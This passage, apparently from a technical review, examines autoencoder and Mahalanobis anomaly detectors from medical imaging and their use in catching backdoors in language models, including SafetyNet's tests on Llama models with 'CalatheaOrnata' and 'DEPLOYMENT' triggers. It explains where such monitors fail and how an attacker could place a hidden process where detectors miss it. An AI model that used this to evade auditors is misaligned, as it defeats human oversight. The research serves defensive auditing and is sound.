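The sum of squared errors averages 10² + 0.1², or about 100, on benign inputs, and about 101 when the hidden process is active. But ordinary variation in direction A gives the benign score a standard deviation of about 141, so the increase of 1 is invisible. Dividing each error by its usual size before squaring changes this:

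s = (error in A / 10)² + (error in B / 0.1)²

| Score | Benign average | Benign standard deviation | Average with the hidden process | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 100 | 141 | 101 | 0.51 |
| Sum after dividing by the usual size | 2 | 2 | 102 | nearly 1 |

With the rescaled score, an auditor could set the threshold at 14. Fewer than one benign input in a thousand would exceed it, and almost every input with the hidden process would. The autoencoder and its reconstructions are the same in both rows.

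*ARES* (2022) explains the difference statistically. Ranking inputs by summed squared error is the same as ranking them by how improbable their errors are if the errors are normally distributed, independent and have the same variance in every direction. When some directions are much noisier than others, the plain sum gives the noisy ones too much influence.

The errors themselves have to be uneven, though, and uneven activations do not guarantee that. An autoencoder that minimises squared error reduces its loss most by reconstructing the directions in which activations vary most. *SubspaceAD* (2026), a detector for image defects, uses the simplest linear version of this. It keeps the main directions of normal variation and scores whatever lies outside them, so the directions with the most variation contribute no error. The score still weights the remaining directions equally, and a hidden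 process that acts only within the retained directions would not change it.

### What rescaling assumes

In the example, the auditor knows the usual error in each direction and the errors are independent. In practice the auditor has to estimate both their sizes and their correlations from the trusted set. With r as the error vector, μ as its benign mean and Σ as its benign covariance matrix, which records how the errors vary together, the rescaled score becomes

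s = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, applied to reconstruction errors instead of activations. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial control systems, fits such a mean and covariance to errors on normal data. It treats the normal reference, the model and the scoring rule as separate places where detection can fail. In the two-direction example, only the scoring rule fails.

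Correlations can matter as much as the size of the errors. Suppose that two errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, so they nearly always move together. A hidden process then raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1. Each value is still ordinary on its own, so the average score rises only from 2 to 4 if we just divide each error by its standard deviation. With the full covariance, it rises from 2 to 202, because the two errors almost never move apart on benign inputs. The shuffled brain patch similarly combined ordinary values in an unusual way.

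Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, tested these choices on activations from an image classifier. They ran photographs of manufactured objects and materials through the classifier and measured, without an autoencoder, how far each test image's activations lay from the average for flawless items. At the best layer, plain distance detected defects with an AUROC of 0.829. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation raised this only to 0.851, whereas the full Mahalanobis distance reached 0.967.

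The signs of a defect lay mostly in directions where normal data varies little. When the team kept only the directions that account for 99% of normal variance, AUROC fell to 0.934. When they kept only the directions that account for the last 1%, it was 0.961, almost as good as using all of them. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports a similar result for image classifiers, where unfamiliar and adversarial images varied more than normal ones even along directions with little normal variance. These results make the illustration more realistic, but they concern activations in image models, and a hidden process in a language model need not act in low-variance directions.

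If the hidden process acts in a noisy direction, rescaling helps little. A shift of 10 in direction A is no larger than the usual error there, so the rescaled score would rise only from 2 to 3. An attacker who knows which directions the autoencoder reconstructs badly could try to put the hidden process there.

The large number of directions is also a problem. With 4,096 independent directions, the rescaled score averages 4,096 on benign inputs, with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift in one direction by ten of its own standard deviations adds only 100 to the score, which brings AUROC down to about 0.78. The auditor could instead use the largest single rescaled error, which exceeds 5 on only about one in 400 benign inputs. That would catch a shift concentrated in one of the measured directions, but could miss one spread thinly over many.

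The covariance is also hard to estimate. With fewer trusted examples than directions, the matrix has no inverse, and with only slightly more, the inverse is unstable. To address this, Rippel and colleagues mixed the estimate with a simpler matrix that has the same variance in every direction. Even with this change and artificially varied copies of the training images, their best model flagged 44.7% of normal test images at a threshold meant to flag 0.3%. In another classifier, dividing by the standard deviation often failed because some activations were zero for every normal image.

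Rescaling also magnifies harmless changes. If a new but harmless kind of prompt shifts direction B by 1, its score rises just as much as the score for the hidden process. Directions that vary little on the trusted set are useful only if that set is broad enough to show that they vary little on all benign inputs. Rescaling therefore helps with premise 4 but makes premise 1 harder to meet.

Finally, a single covariance matrix assumes that reconstruction error on normal data has the same distribution for every input. *ARES* argues that the distribution typically depends on where the input lies in the autoencoder's latent space. For instance, a detector might reconstruct English prose well and computer code badly. A standard deviation averaged over both would be too large for prose and too small for code.

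Medical researchers have tried two forms of rescaling. In *Leveraging healthy population variability in deep learning unsupervised anomaly detection*, Solal, Hassanaly and Burgos (2023) divided the error at each point of a brain scan by the standard deviation of healthy people's scans at that point. They trained a VAE on positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which here show how much glucose brain tissue uses, and simulated the reduced activity typical of Alzheimer's disease in 50 healthy test scans. Rescaling raised the average correlation between the error map and the true affected area from 0.441 to 0.487.

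This gain is modest, perhaps partly because they divided by the variation in healthy scans instead of the variation in reconstruction errors. A region can vary greatly between people and still be easy to reconstruct. Solal and colleagues acknowledge that errors caused by an imperfect model are still hard to distinguish from errors caused by disease.

A method called AE-U estimates the errors directly, and separately for each image. As *Dual-distribution discrepancy with self-supervised refinement for anomaly detection in medical images* (2022) describes it, the network outputs a variance σ² for each pixel along with the reconstruction. Training minimises the average of

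(x − x̂)² / σ² + log σ²

The network can reduce the first term by predicting a large variance where it expects a large error, but the second term penalises it for doing so everywhere. The best prediction at each pixel is the expected squared error. Healthy edges therefore get a large σ² and a lower score, which reduces false alarms, but a lesion at such an edge also gets a lower score.

### Training the model to remove noise

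Rescaling leaves the reconstructions as they are. Denoising autoencoders improve them without relying on a short code. Kascenas, Pugeault and O'Neil (2022), in *Denoising Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain MRI*, added random noise n to each healthy slice and trained a network f to recover the original:

loss = average of (x − f(x + n))²

The network can't succeed by copying its input, because the input is noisy. It therefore needs no bottleneck and can have skip connections, which carry fine detail directly from its early layers to its late ones. After training, it receives the scan without added noise. If it removes a lesion as it would remove noise, the lesion appears in the error map, while healthy folds and edges pass through almost unchanged.

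Kascenas made the noise by drawing random values on a coarse 16 × 16 grid and smoothly enlarging them to 128 × 128 pixels, which produces soft blotches. Independent noise in each pixel worked much worse, as did a uniform change to the whole image. He suspects that performance depends on how closely the noise resembles the anomalies.

His thesis compares the method with other autoencoders on tumours in 251 patients. Each slice combined four types of magnetic resonance image. The median filter in the table replaces each error with the median of the errors around it, which removes isolated specks.

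| Model | Average precision | With a median filter |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with a large code | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| VAE with a 128-number code | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The autoencoder with the large code rebuilt the tumours, while the VAE removed them but blurred everything else. Filtering nearly doubled the VAE's score, so much of its error on normal tissue must have been fine speckle. The denoising autoencoder largely avoided both problems. But these tumours are usually bright on one of the four image types, and a brightness threshold with the same filter scored 0.80.

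In one image type, T1, the tumours are darker than their surroundings but have no extreme values. On T1 images alone, the filtered denoising autoencoder reached only 0.30. Some of that decline must come from having one image type instead of four. But another detector, which Kascenas trained to judge whether a small patch fits its surroundings, reached 0.46 on the same images, which suggests that scoring by pixel error was part of the problem. The denoising autoencoder was also one of the two models that missed the shuffled square.

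It could also fail in the opposite way, by reconstructing a large tumour almost perfectly. Kascenas concludes that reconstruction of anomalies is "unpredictable rather than consistently poor". The method is also very sensitive to contaminated training data. When tumour slices made up about 1% of that data, its average precision fell from 0.83 to 0.24, while the patch-matching detector's fell only from 0.81 to 0.66.

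An auditor could train a denoising autoencoder on activations in the same way, by adding noise to benign vectors. The hard part would be choosing the noise, because nobody knows what a hidden process looks like in activation space, whereas soft blotches are a reasonable guess at what a tumour looks like in a scan.

### Comparing patterns instead of pixels

The blind spot for texture needs a different repair. *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation* (2018) had already found that pixel errors miss fabric defects whose brightness is close to that of the normal material. It proposed comparing small patches by structural similarity (SSIM). For a patch p of the image and the matching patch q of the reconstruction, SSIM is

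SSIM = (2μₚμ_q + C₁)(2σₚ_q + C₂) / [(μₚ² + μ_q² + C₁)(σₚ² + σ_q² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² is its variance, σₚ_q is the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. If one patch is a shuffled version of the other, the averages and variances match but the covariance is close to zero, so SSIM is low and the detector can flag the patch.

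In *Unsupervised Anomaly Localization with Structural Feature-Autoencoders*, Meissen, Paetzold and colleagues (2022) applied SSIM to learned features. They passed each brain slice through an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs and trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the activations of the classifier's early layers. They then compared the reconstructed activations with the originals.

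The test included one of the warps that were hard to detect in the earlier study. A standard pixel autoencoder had an average precision of 0.048, against 0.019 for random guessing. Using SSIM on pixels raised it to 0.090. An existing method that reconstructs learned features reached 0.080 with or without SSIM, because its network handles each location separately. The new method, whose network also takes in the surrounding area, reached 0.431. It also beat every other detector in the comparison on real tumours in T1 images.

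The improvement came with lower resolution. The feature maps measured at most 32 × 32, so the method could miss small lesions. It also raised false alarms over large areas in slices far from the centre of the brain, where the anatomy differs.

A detector for AI internals already has one part of this repair, because it works on learned features. It can't use the other part, grouping values into patches, because the entries of an activation vector have no natural neighbours. The closest substitute is the covariance of the errors, which is hard to estimate. The brain-scan detector took its features from a separate classifier that nobody had reason to distrust, whereas an auditor looking for a backdoor has to take them from the suspect model itself.

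## Why a model of normal data can reproduce anomalies

Rescaling errors or comparing patches helps only if the reconstruction leaves the anomaly out. If the autoencoder reproduces the anomaly, the reconstruction error is close to zero and no scoring rule can detect the anomaly from it. Nothing in ordinary training enforces premise 3, that an autoencoder trained only on normal data won't reproduce anomalies, and the premise fails even in very simple cases.

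### Copying the input minimises the loss

The training loss measures only the average error on normal inputs, and a detector needs more than a low value of it. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, write an abnormal scan as x + δ, where x is the healthy version of the scan and δ is the lesion. An ideal autoencoder would meet two conditions:

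D(E(x)) = x

D(E(x + δ)) = x

The training loss penalizes errors in reconstructing normal inputs, but it doesn't penalize accurate reconstruction of anomalies. A network that returned every input unchanged would have a loss of zero, the lowest possible, but it would also return an anomalous input x + δ unchanged and so detect nothing. Researchers call this solution the identical shortcut.

Real networks can come close to it. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested it on degraded ones. They measured accuracy in decibels, where 20 more decibels mean a typical error ten times smaller. The autoencoder scored 63.0 on sharp photographs and 62.7 on heavily blurred ones, so its typical error on both was below a thousandth of the brightness range. Its AUROC averaged only 0.57 over seven blur settings.

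The usual defence against reproducing anomalies is to make the network compress each input into a short code. This stops the network from returning every possible input unchanged, but it may still return many inputs that are unlike anything in its training data.

### Zero error far from the data

Suppose that normal cases are points in three dimensions. They all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, in the plane where the third coordinate is zero. A two-number code is then enough. The encoder keeps the first two coordinates and the decoder puts back a zero:

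(x, y, z) → (x, y) → (x, y, 0)

The reconstruction error is the size of z, whatever x and y are.

| Input | Distance from the normal region | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (100, 0, 0) | 99 | 0 |

The detector ranks a point just above the plane as more anomalous than a point on the plane that is very far from all the data, because training has fixed the directions in which normal points vary but not how far they vary in each direction.

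Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that the same failure exists in general for linear methods. They begin with principal component analysis, which keeps the d directions in which the data vary most. Let V be the matrix whose columns are those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The reconstruction of a row vector a is then aVVᵀ. Now let a be any combination of the main directions, a = cVᵀ. Because VᵀV is the identity matrix,

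aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The error is zero for every c. We can put a as far from every normal case as we like by choosing a long enough c that points away from the data. A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum keeps the same directions, so the proof also applies to it.

This shows that undetectable anomalies exist, but real anomalies need not be among them. A linear autoencoder that compresses a 64 × 64 image (4,096 pixels) to 128 numbers would remove almost all of a random disturbance, because on average only 128/4,096 of the disturbance's squared length, or about 3%, lies in directions the autoencoder can reproduce. But lesions are not random. Like healthy tissue, they consist of edges and smooth patches of grey, so an autoencoder that has learned to reproduce healthy tissue can probably reproduce a good part of a lesion.

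### Low error between and beyond the normal cases

Nonlinear autoencoders can fit curved or scattered data, so they could in principle avoid the problem. Many use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is linear. Bouman and Heskes suggest that few units switch beyond the edge of the training data, so reconstruction error can stay low along straight lines leading away from that data.

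When small ReLU autoencoders with a one-number code were trained on a single cloud of 100 points in two dimensions, the reconstruction error was lower in an area well outside the cloud than in much of the cloud itself. Using sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, largely prevented this. But when the data formed two clusters, the sigmoid autoencoder had a band of low error between them, where there were no data.

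A larger test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They then decoded a grid of codes into images and ran each image through the autoencoder. One image had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. The image shared some features with the training digits but didn't resemble any of them. After training on 0s and 1s, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the real digits had errors of at least 1.61.

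These images came from the decoder itself, which made them easy to reconstruct, and the two-number code reconstructed real digits poorly, so the test doesn't measure how often natural anomalies escape detection. But it shows that a very short code doesn't guarantee detection, and that somebody with access to a detector can search for inputs it will miss.

The failures were also erratic. They appeared for only some choices of digits and some random starting points, and some regions of low error vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes conclude that a developer with only normal data cannot judge whether a network will fail later. Some of the generalisation was welcome, though. One low-error region with few training examples produced slanted 1s, which most users would accept as normal.

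Yamaç and colleagues found the problem with real digits as well. To see why it arises, suppose one kind of normal case lies along the x-axis and another along the y-axis. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both kinds must also reconstruct (0.7, 0.7, 0), which belongs to neither, because a linear map that leaves two vectors unchanged also leaves their sum unchanged. A nonlinear network could reconstruct only points on the two axes, but reconstructing the whole plane gives the same training loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor the narrower solution.

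They call this failure join blindness, after the mathematical term for the smallest flat space that contains all the normal kinds. Their autoencoder, also trained on 4s, 5s and 7s, reconstructed a 1 with a small error but an 8 with a large one. The same detector can therefore catch one anomaly and miss another that looks just as foreign to a person.

### What a short code rules out

Some researchers have blamed missed anomalies on the identical shortcut and added complicated modules to prevent it. Cai and colleagues argue that a short code is enough. Let D be the number of values that enter the layer which produces the code, and let d be the length of the code. That layer multiplies its input by a D × d matrix W₁, and the next layer multiplies the code by a d × D matrix W₂. Perfect copying requires

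W₁W₂ = I

where I is the D × D identity matrix. This amounts to D² equations in 2Dd unknowns. Their Proposition 1 states that there are too many equations to solve if d < D/2, so the autoencoder cannot learn to copy everything.

The proposition is true, but its bound is weaker than it needs to be. The product W₁W₂ has rank at most d, so its outputs span at most d dimensions, whereas the identity matrix has rank D. Exact copying is therefore impossible for every d below D, and the D/2 threshold is unnecessary. The proof also treats the layers as linear, although the experiments put ReLU units after them. The conclusion still holds, because a theorem in topology shows that no continuous encoder and decoder can copy a full D-dimensional region through fewer than D numbers.

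Cai and colleagues set D to 1,024 and found that errors on chest X-rays stopped falling once d exceeded 512. They take this as support for their bound. But since exact copying remains impossible until d reaches 1,024, the plateau probably has another cause, such as the limited capacity of the rest of the network.

Neither bound prevents an autoencoder from copying particular anomalies. The three-dimensional example meets the looser bound, since its code is shorter than its input. If we put the same plane in five dimensions, d is 2 and D/2 is 2.5, so the stricter bound is also met, but the autoencoder still reproduces (100, 0, 0, 0, 0) exactly.

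Proposition 2 describes what the code should contain. Entropy, written H, is the average amount of information needed to specify something, and mutual information, written I( ; ), is how much one thing reveals about another. If x is a normal scan, xₐ an abnormal one and z the code, the best autoencoder satisfies

I(x; z) = H(x)

I(xₐ; z) = H(x)

The first equation requires the code to keep all the information about healthy anatomy. The second requires the code of an abnormal scan to contain that information and nothing about the lesion. Ordinary training optimizes only for the first. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the entropy of the code until it matches the entropy of the normal data, most simply by shortening the code.

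The proof assumes that an abnormal scan still contains everything in its healthy version, which is doubtful for a large tumour that hides or displaces tissue. A more serious problem is that entropy is an average over a set of cases, and the developer has only normal cases. In the plane example, the two-number code holds only the information that normal points require. Yet the encoder also gives (100, 0, 0) its own code, and the decoder recovers the point from it. So the right entropy on normal data does not guarantee that the second equation holds.

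### The best code length depends on the anomaly

Cai and colleagues tested their theory by shortening the code from 128 numbers to 1. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a benchmark of thirty medical detectors, includes the same results and adds more datasets, including skin images. The values below are AUROCs for whole images.

| Code length | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Brain tumours | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
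| 128 | 0.605 | 0.865 | 0.758 |
| 64 | 0.607 | 0.868 | 0.754 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.871 | 0.755 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.859 | 0.745 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.841 | 0.745 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.708 | 0.678 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.473 | 0.640 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.366 | 0.610 |

On the X-rays, where the anomalies are cloudy areas in the lungs, detection was best with a code of four numbers. Longer codes probably let the network reproduce the cloudy areas, while shorter ones lost too much healthy anatomy. Detection was also best with four numbers on a second chest X-ray collection, where AUROC fell slightly below 0.5 with 64 or 128.

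Detecting brain tumours required a longer code because healthy brain slices vary more than healthy chest X-rays, and the network has to represent that variation. The slices vary partly because they come from different heights in the head. With a code of one number, AUROC fell to 0.366, so tumour slices tended to have smaller errors than healthy ones. The tumour slices were generally darker, and darkness alone gave an AUROC of 0.804 in the benchmark. A very crude reconstruction may have smaller errors on dark images because there is less brightness to reproduce.

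The skin images show almost the opposite pattern to the X-rays. Here the normal images are ordinary moles and the anomalies are six other kinds of skin lesion, so an abnormal image isn't a normal one with something added. *MedIAnomaly* suggests that a longer code helps the network reconstruct moles but not these other lesions, because they are so unlike moles. The benchmark's results on its other dataset of this type, microscope images of tissue, could not confirm this because the autoencoder scored below 0.5 at every code length.

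All of these best lengths come from tests on labelled anomalies, which this kind of detector is not supposed to need, and low error on normal scans is a poor guide to the best length. A length chosen for one dataset can also work poorly on another. The best length for X-rays would reduce the AUROC for brain tumours from 0.871 to 0.708, and the best length for brain tumours would reduce the AUROC for X-rays from 0.729 to 0.628. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and hope to estimate the entropy of normal data directly.

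Even a good estimate of the normal data's dimension might not tell us how large to make the code. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) describes the natural expectation that detection is best when the code has as many numbers as the normal data have dimensions, but also shows why the shape of the data matters. If the normal points lie on a circle, one number, the angle, identifies each of them, but a continuous encoder cannot map the whole circle to a line without giving some different points the same code. With two numbers the encoder can keep every point distinct, but the autoencoder may then also reproduce every point inside the circle, even though none of those points is normal.

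The size of the rest of the network can also affect detection. In a test on photographs of faces, *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) found that small networks detected anomalies best, large ones second best, and medium-sized ones worst. The training data included anomalies, so the result may not hold for networks trained on a clean, trusted set.

### Fidelity against selectivity

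A detector must reconstruct normal data accurately (fidelity) and fail to reconstruct anything else (selectivity). Changes that improve one often worsen the other. Baur and colleagues examined this in their 2020 comparison by measuring reconstruction errors on healthy tissue and lesions separately. The table gives their results for one collection of MS scans, with errors relative to the plain autoencoder's.

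| Model | Error on healthy tissue | Error on lesions | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, 128-number code | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.271 |
| Spatial autoencoder, 8,192-number code | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.130 |
| VAE, 128-number code | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.399 |
| f-AnoGAN, 128-number code | 3.9 | 2.6 | 0.448 |

The spatial autoencoder arranges its code as an 8 × 8 grid with 128 numbers at each position, which preserves more detail. It reconstructed healthy tissue more accurately than the plain autoencoder, but its error on lesions fell even more, and it detected lesions less than half as well. f-AnoGAN combines an encoder with a generator that has learned to produce realistic healthy slices. Its error on healthy tissue was almost four times that of the plain autoencoder, yet it detected lesions best of the four.

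Baur and colleagues found that, across all their methods, the best sign of good detection was a clear separation between the error distributions for healthy tissue and lesions. On two of the three MS collections, a model's error on lesions also indicated how well it detected them, and its error on healthy tissue was less informative. On brain tumours, models with larger errors on healthy tissue tended to detect better. Baur and colleagues suspect that models that reconstruct scans well also reconstruct tumours well, which fits the reversal that Meissen and colleagues later produced with artificial lesions.

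The pattern has exceptions. The spatial autoencoder detected tumours slightly better than the plain one, and the correlations almost disappeared on the third MS collection, where lesions had poor contrast. The models also differ in ways other than fidelity, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of fidelity. Baur and colleagues still want more accurate reconstructions, because a blurred image cannot reveal a very small lesion.

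A model with low fidelity can also give anomalies lower anomaly scores than normal data when the anomalies are simpler. Yamaç and colleagues trained a VAE on sharp photographs, but it reconstructed heavily blurred ones more accurately, at 37.0 decibels compared with 27.6 for sharp ones. The VAE reproduced mostly coarse shapes, so it had less error on images without fine detail. Its AUROC averaged 0.13 across the blur settings because it usually gave blurred photographs lower scores than sharp ones.

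To improve selectivity, Yamaç and colleagues changed the loss. They add a disturbance e to a normal input x, which gives x̃ = x + e, and let the network reconstruct the result as x̂. With ordinary distance, the added part of the loss is

‖x̂ − x‖ + max(0, α‖e‖ − ‖x̂ − x̃‖)

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input, as in a denoising autoencoder. The second term penalises the network if the reconstruction stays too close to the disturbed input, and α determines how far away it has to be.

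On photographs, the change raised the average AUROC for blur from 0.57 to 0.89 but reduced reconstruction accuracy on sharp images from 63.0 to 43.4 decibels. The training disturbances included artificial blur, noise and compression but not rain or underwater images, which the detector also recognised. On MNIST, the change raised AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine had made more difference, raising AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, presumably because two numbers were too few to represent the normal digits. Yamaç and colleagues can guarantee the effect only near the disturbances used in training.

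A closer fit to normal data doesn't always make detection worse, either. *GT-PSSM* (2026), which introduces a detector for measurements over time, cites earlier work where it did, but in its own model fit and detection improved together during training. A developer would need labelled anomalies to know which case applies.

### Why language models may need a longer code

None of these experiments measured the trade-off on a language model's activations, so we can only infer its consequences there. Healthy chest X-rays show the same organs in roughly the same places, and a code of just four numbers gave the best result. Brain slices varied more, and the best code length for them was about 16 or 32. A trusted set of prompts might contain fiction, legal questions, arithmetic and computer code in dozens of languages. An autoencoder would probably need a far longer code to reconstruct the activations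 for all of them. A longer code gives a hidden process more room to change the activations without increasing the error.

How much this matters depends on which activation directions the hidden process changes. Suppose a linear autoencoder compresses vectors of 4,096 activations to 1,000 numbers. If a backdoor shifts the activations in a random direction, about three quarters of the shift's squared length remains in the reconstruction error. If the backdoor instead uses directions that benign prompts also use, the autoencoder may reproduce the whole shift. The shared language heads in the Gaperon models make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

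The sparse autoencoder that Chen and colleagues used has a code longer than the activation vector, so neither the D/2 bound nor the stricter rank argument applies. Instead, the small number of code entries active at once limits copying. This limit keeps the autoencoder from reproducing every sum of benign activations, but it still allows a vast number of combinations that never occur in the trusted set. If a hidden process combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way, the autoencoder may reconstruct the result accurately. Training a reference model to imitate the suspect model avoids having to choose a code length, but it also removes the bottleneck that would limit copying.

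An auditor could check the code as well as the reconstruction error. In the plane example, the point (100, 0, 0) has no error, but its code, (100, 0), is far from the codes of all normal points. Bouman and Heskes doubt that such checks are reliable in general, because an anomaly can have a code close to those of normal cases. For example, the blend of a 0 and a 1 came from the border between the codes of the two digits.

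Choosing the code length would remain difficult, because the best length seems to depend partly on the kind of anomaly. The best lengths for skin images and chest X-rays were at opposite ends of the range. An auditor could plant backdoors in a copy of the model and choose the length that best detects them. But if those backdoors changed the activations drastically, the auditor might choose a code long enough to reproduce the smaller changes caused by a subtler backdoor.

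## Reconstructing a language model's activations to catch backdoors

Two studies have trained autoencoders on a language model's benign activations and measured the reconstruction error on prompts that trigger a backdoor. One reports nearly perfect detection, but in the other, a detector of the same type sometimes did worse than guessing.

### Three kinds of autoencoder and their scores

The auditor first runs the trusted set through the language model and stores the activations at a chosen layer. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and many detectors use only the vector at the last token of the prompt. By that point the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer.

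With a plain autoencoder fitted to these vectors, the score for a new prompt is the reconstruction error. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also restricts the codes. For each entry j of the code, its encoder produces a mean mⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ instead of a single number. The network draws zⱼ at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the draws. Training minimises the average of

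‖a − D(z)‖² + β Σ ½(mⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The sum is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, and β sets its weight in the loss. Penalizing the sum during training keeps the codes of normal inputs close to zero. After training, auditors often score inputs by reconstruction error alone, which discards the information in the sum. In the earlier example of points in a plane, (100, 0, 0) had no reconstruction error, but if a VAE gave that point a mean of 100, the sum would be about 5,000.

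With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor can also look at which features are active. An unfamiliar vector may need more features than usual, or features that are rarely active. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine this with the reconstruction error in what they call an energy score:

F = ‖a − D(z)‖² / M + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

M is the median reconstruction error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. A feature active on one example in a thousand adds 6.9 per unit of strength, while one active on half the examples adds nothing.

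### High detection rates in Safety-Net

*SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) presents a monitor that runs four detectors in parallel: an autoencoder and a VAE that score reconstruction error, one that uses principal component analysis, and one that measures Mahalanobis distance. The monitor flags a prompt if any detector does.

They tested it on two of Meta's language models. Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, had a backdoor that made it produce harmful content when the prompt included "CalatheaOrnata". Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, had a backdoor with the trigger word DEPLOYMENT. The benign data for Llama-2 included general requests and prompts from the same collection as the attacks but without the trigger, so the detectors couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic. In a further test, they also planted the DEPLOYMENT backdoor in Llama-2.

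The table shows results for activations at the last token. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts caught, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Detector | Llama-2, plant name | Llama-3, DEPLOYMENT | Llama-2, DEPLOYMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1.00 (0.91) | 1.00 (0.76) | 0.23 (0.39) |
| VAE | 1.00 (0.90) | 0.92 (0.78) | 0.23 (0.40) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 (0.63) | 1.00 (0.89) | 1.00 (0.85) |
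| Combined monitor | 1.00 (0.87) | 1.00 (0.66) | 1.00 (0.71) |

The study's headline result is 96% accuracy, which the combined monitor reaches when it reads attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others). It reaches 100% when it reads activations. Accuracy here means the share of harmful prompts that the monitor catches, so a monitor that flagged every prompt would also reach 100%.

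The AUROCs suggest that false alarms were common. The combined monitor gives only a yes or a no, and for a detector of that kind

AUROC = (share of harmful prompts caught + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

If Chaudhary and Barez computed AUROC from these decisions, the combined monitor flagged about 26% of benign prompts in the first column, 68% in the second and 58% in the third. Their result for Mahalanobis distance on Llama-3 supports this reading. That method caught every harmful prompt and cleared 79% of the benign ones, which gives 0.895 by the formula, close to the reported AUROC of 0.89. A monitor that flags two thirds of benign prompts would be of little use to an auditor.

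Both autoencoders caught fewer than a quarter of the triggered prompts when Llama-2 had the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. The combined monitor caught them all only because it included Mahalanobis distance, which caught them all by itself. The plain autoencoder was steadier on attention patterns, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84 across the three cases, while the VAE's ranged from 0.36 to 0.60.

Chaudhary and Barez also tried to show that the unusual attention patterns help cause the harmful output. They overwrote the patterns one token at a time, and in layers 9 to 12 the model's output changed most when they overwrote those at the trigger. This confirms that the trigger drives the output, as any working trigger must, but not that the reconstruction error comes from the same computation. The trigger is a rare plant name, which might be hard to reconstruct even in a model without a backdoor.

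### Unfamiliar text also raises the score

Suresh and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar text alone can raise a sparse autoencoder's score. They trained a small, 25-million-parameter language model on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes. The model read one character at a time, so a typo did not change how the text was split into tokens. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations for clean stories and tested them on stories with typos.

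Text with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features in layer 6 than clean text. With typos in half the words, the mean energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, many scores were still within the normal range. The energy score also distinguished the children's stories from Shakespeare and modern poetry. Nobody had planted a backdoor in this model, so the higher scores came from the text alone.

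A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also had more active features when exam questions contained typos. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% with typos in only 5% of the words. A high score may therefore be a useful warning that an answer is unreliable, but it is not evidence of a hidden process. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) likewise reports a sharp rise in active features when two language models received inputs as foreign as random noise.

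The tests on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, come closer to the question. Suresh and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks from one collection, so every prompt was adversarial. They picked the 100 features most correlated with success and found that successful prompts activated 10.2 of these on average, against 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Selecting the features this way makes some gap likely, but successful prompts also activated more features overall. That could reflect a difference in how the model processed them, or it could mean that strangely worded prompts succeed more often.

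Reconstruction error may not be the most useful signal from a sparse autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) detect unfamiliar images without it, by comparing the features an image activates with the average for the class the classifier predicts. With one classifier, this gave a mean AUROC of 0.924 on unfamiliar kinds of images, the best of eight methods. The most informative layer varied with the type of image. If the same is true of backdoors, an auditor who monitors a single layer could easily choose the wrong one.

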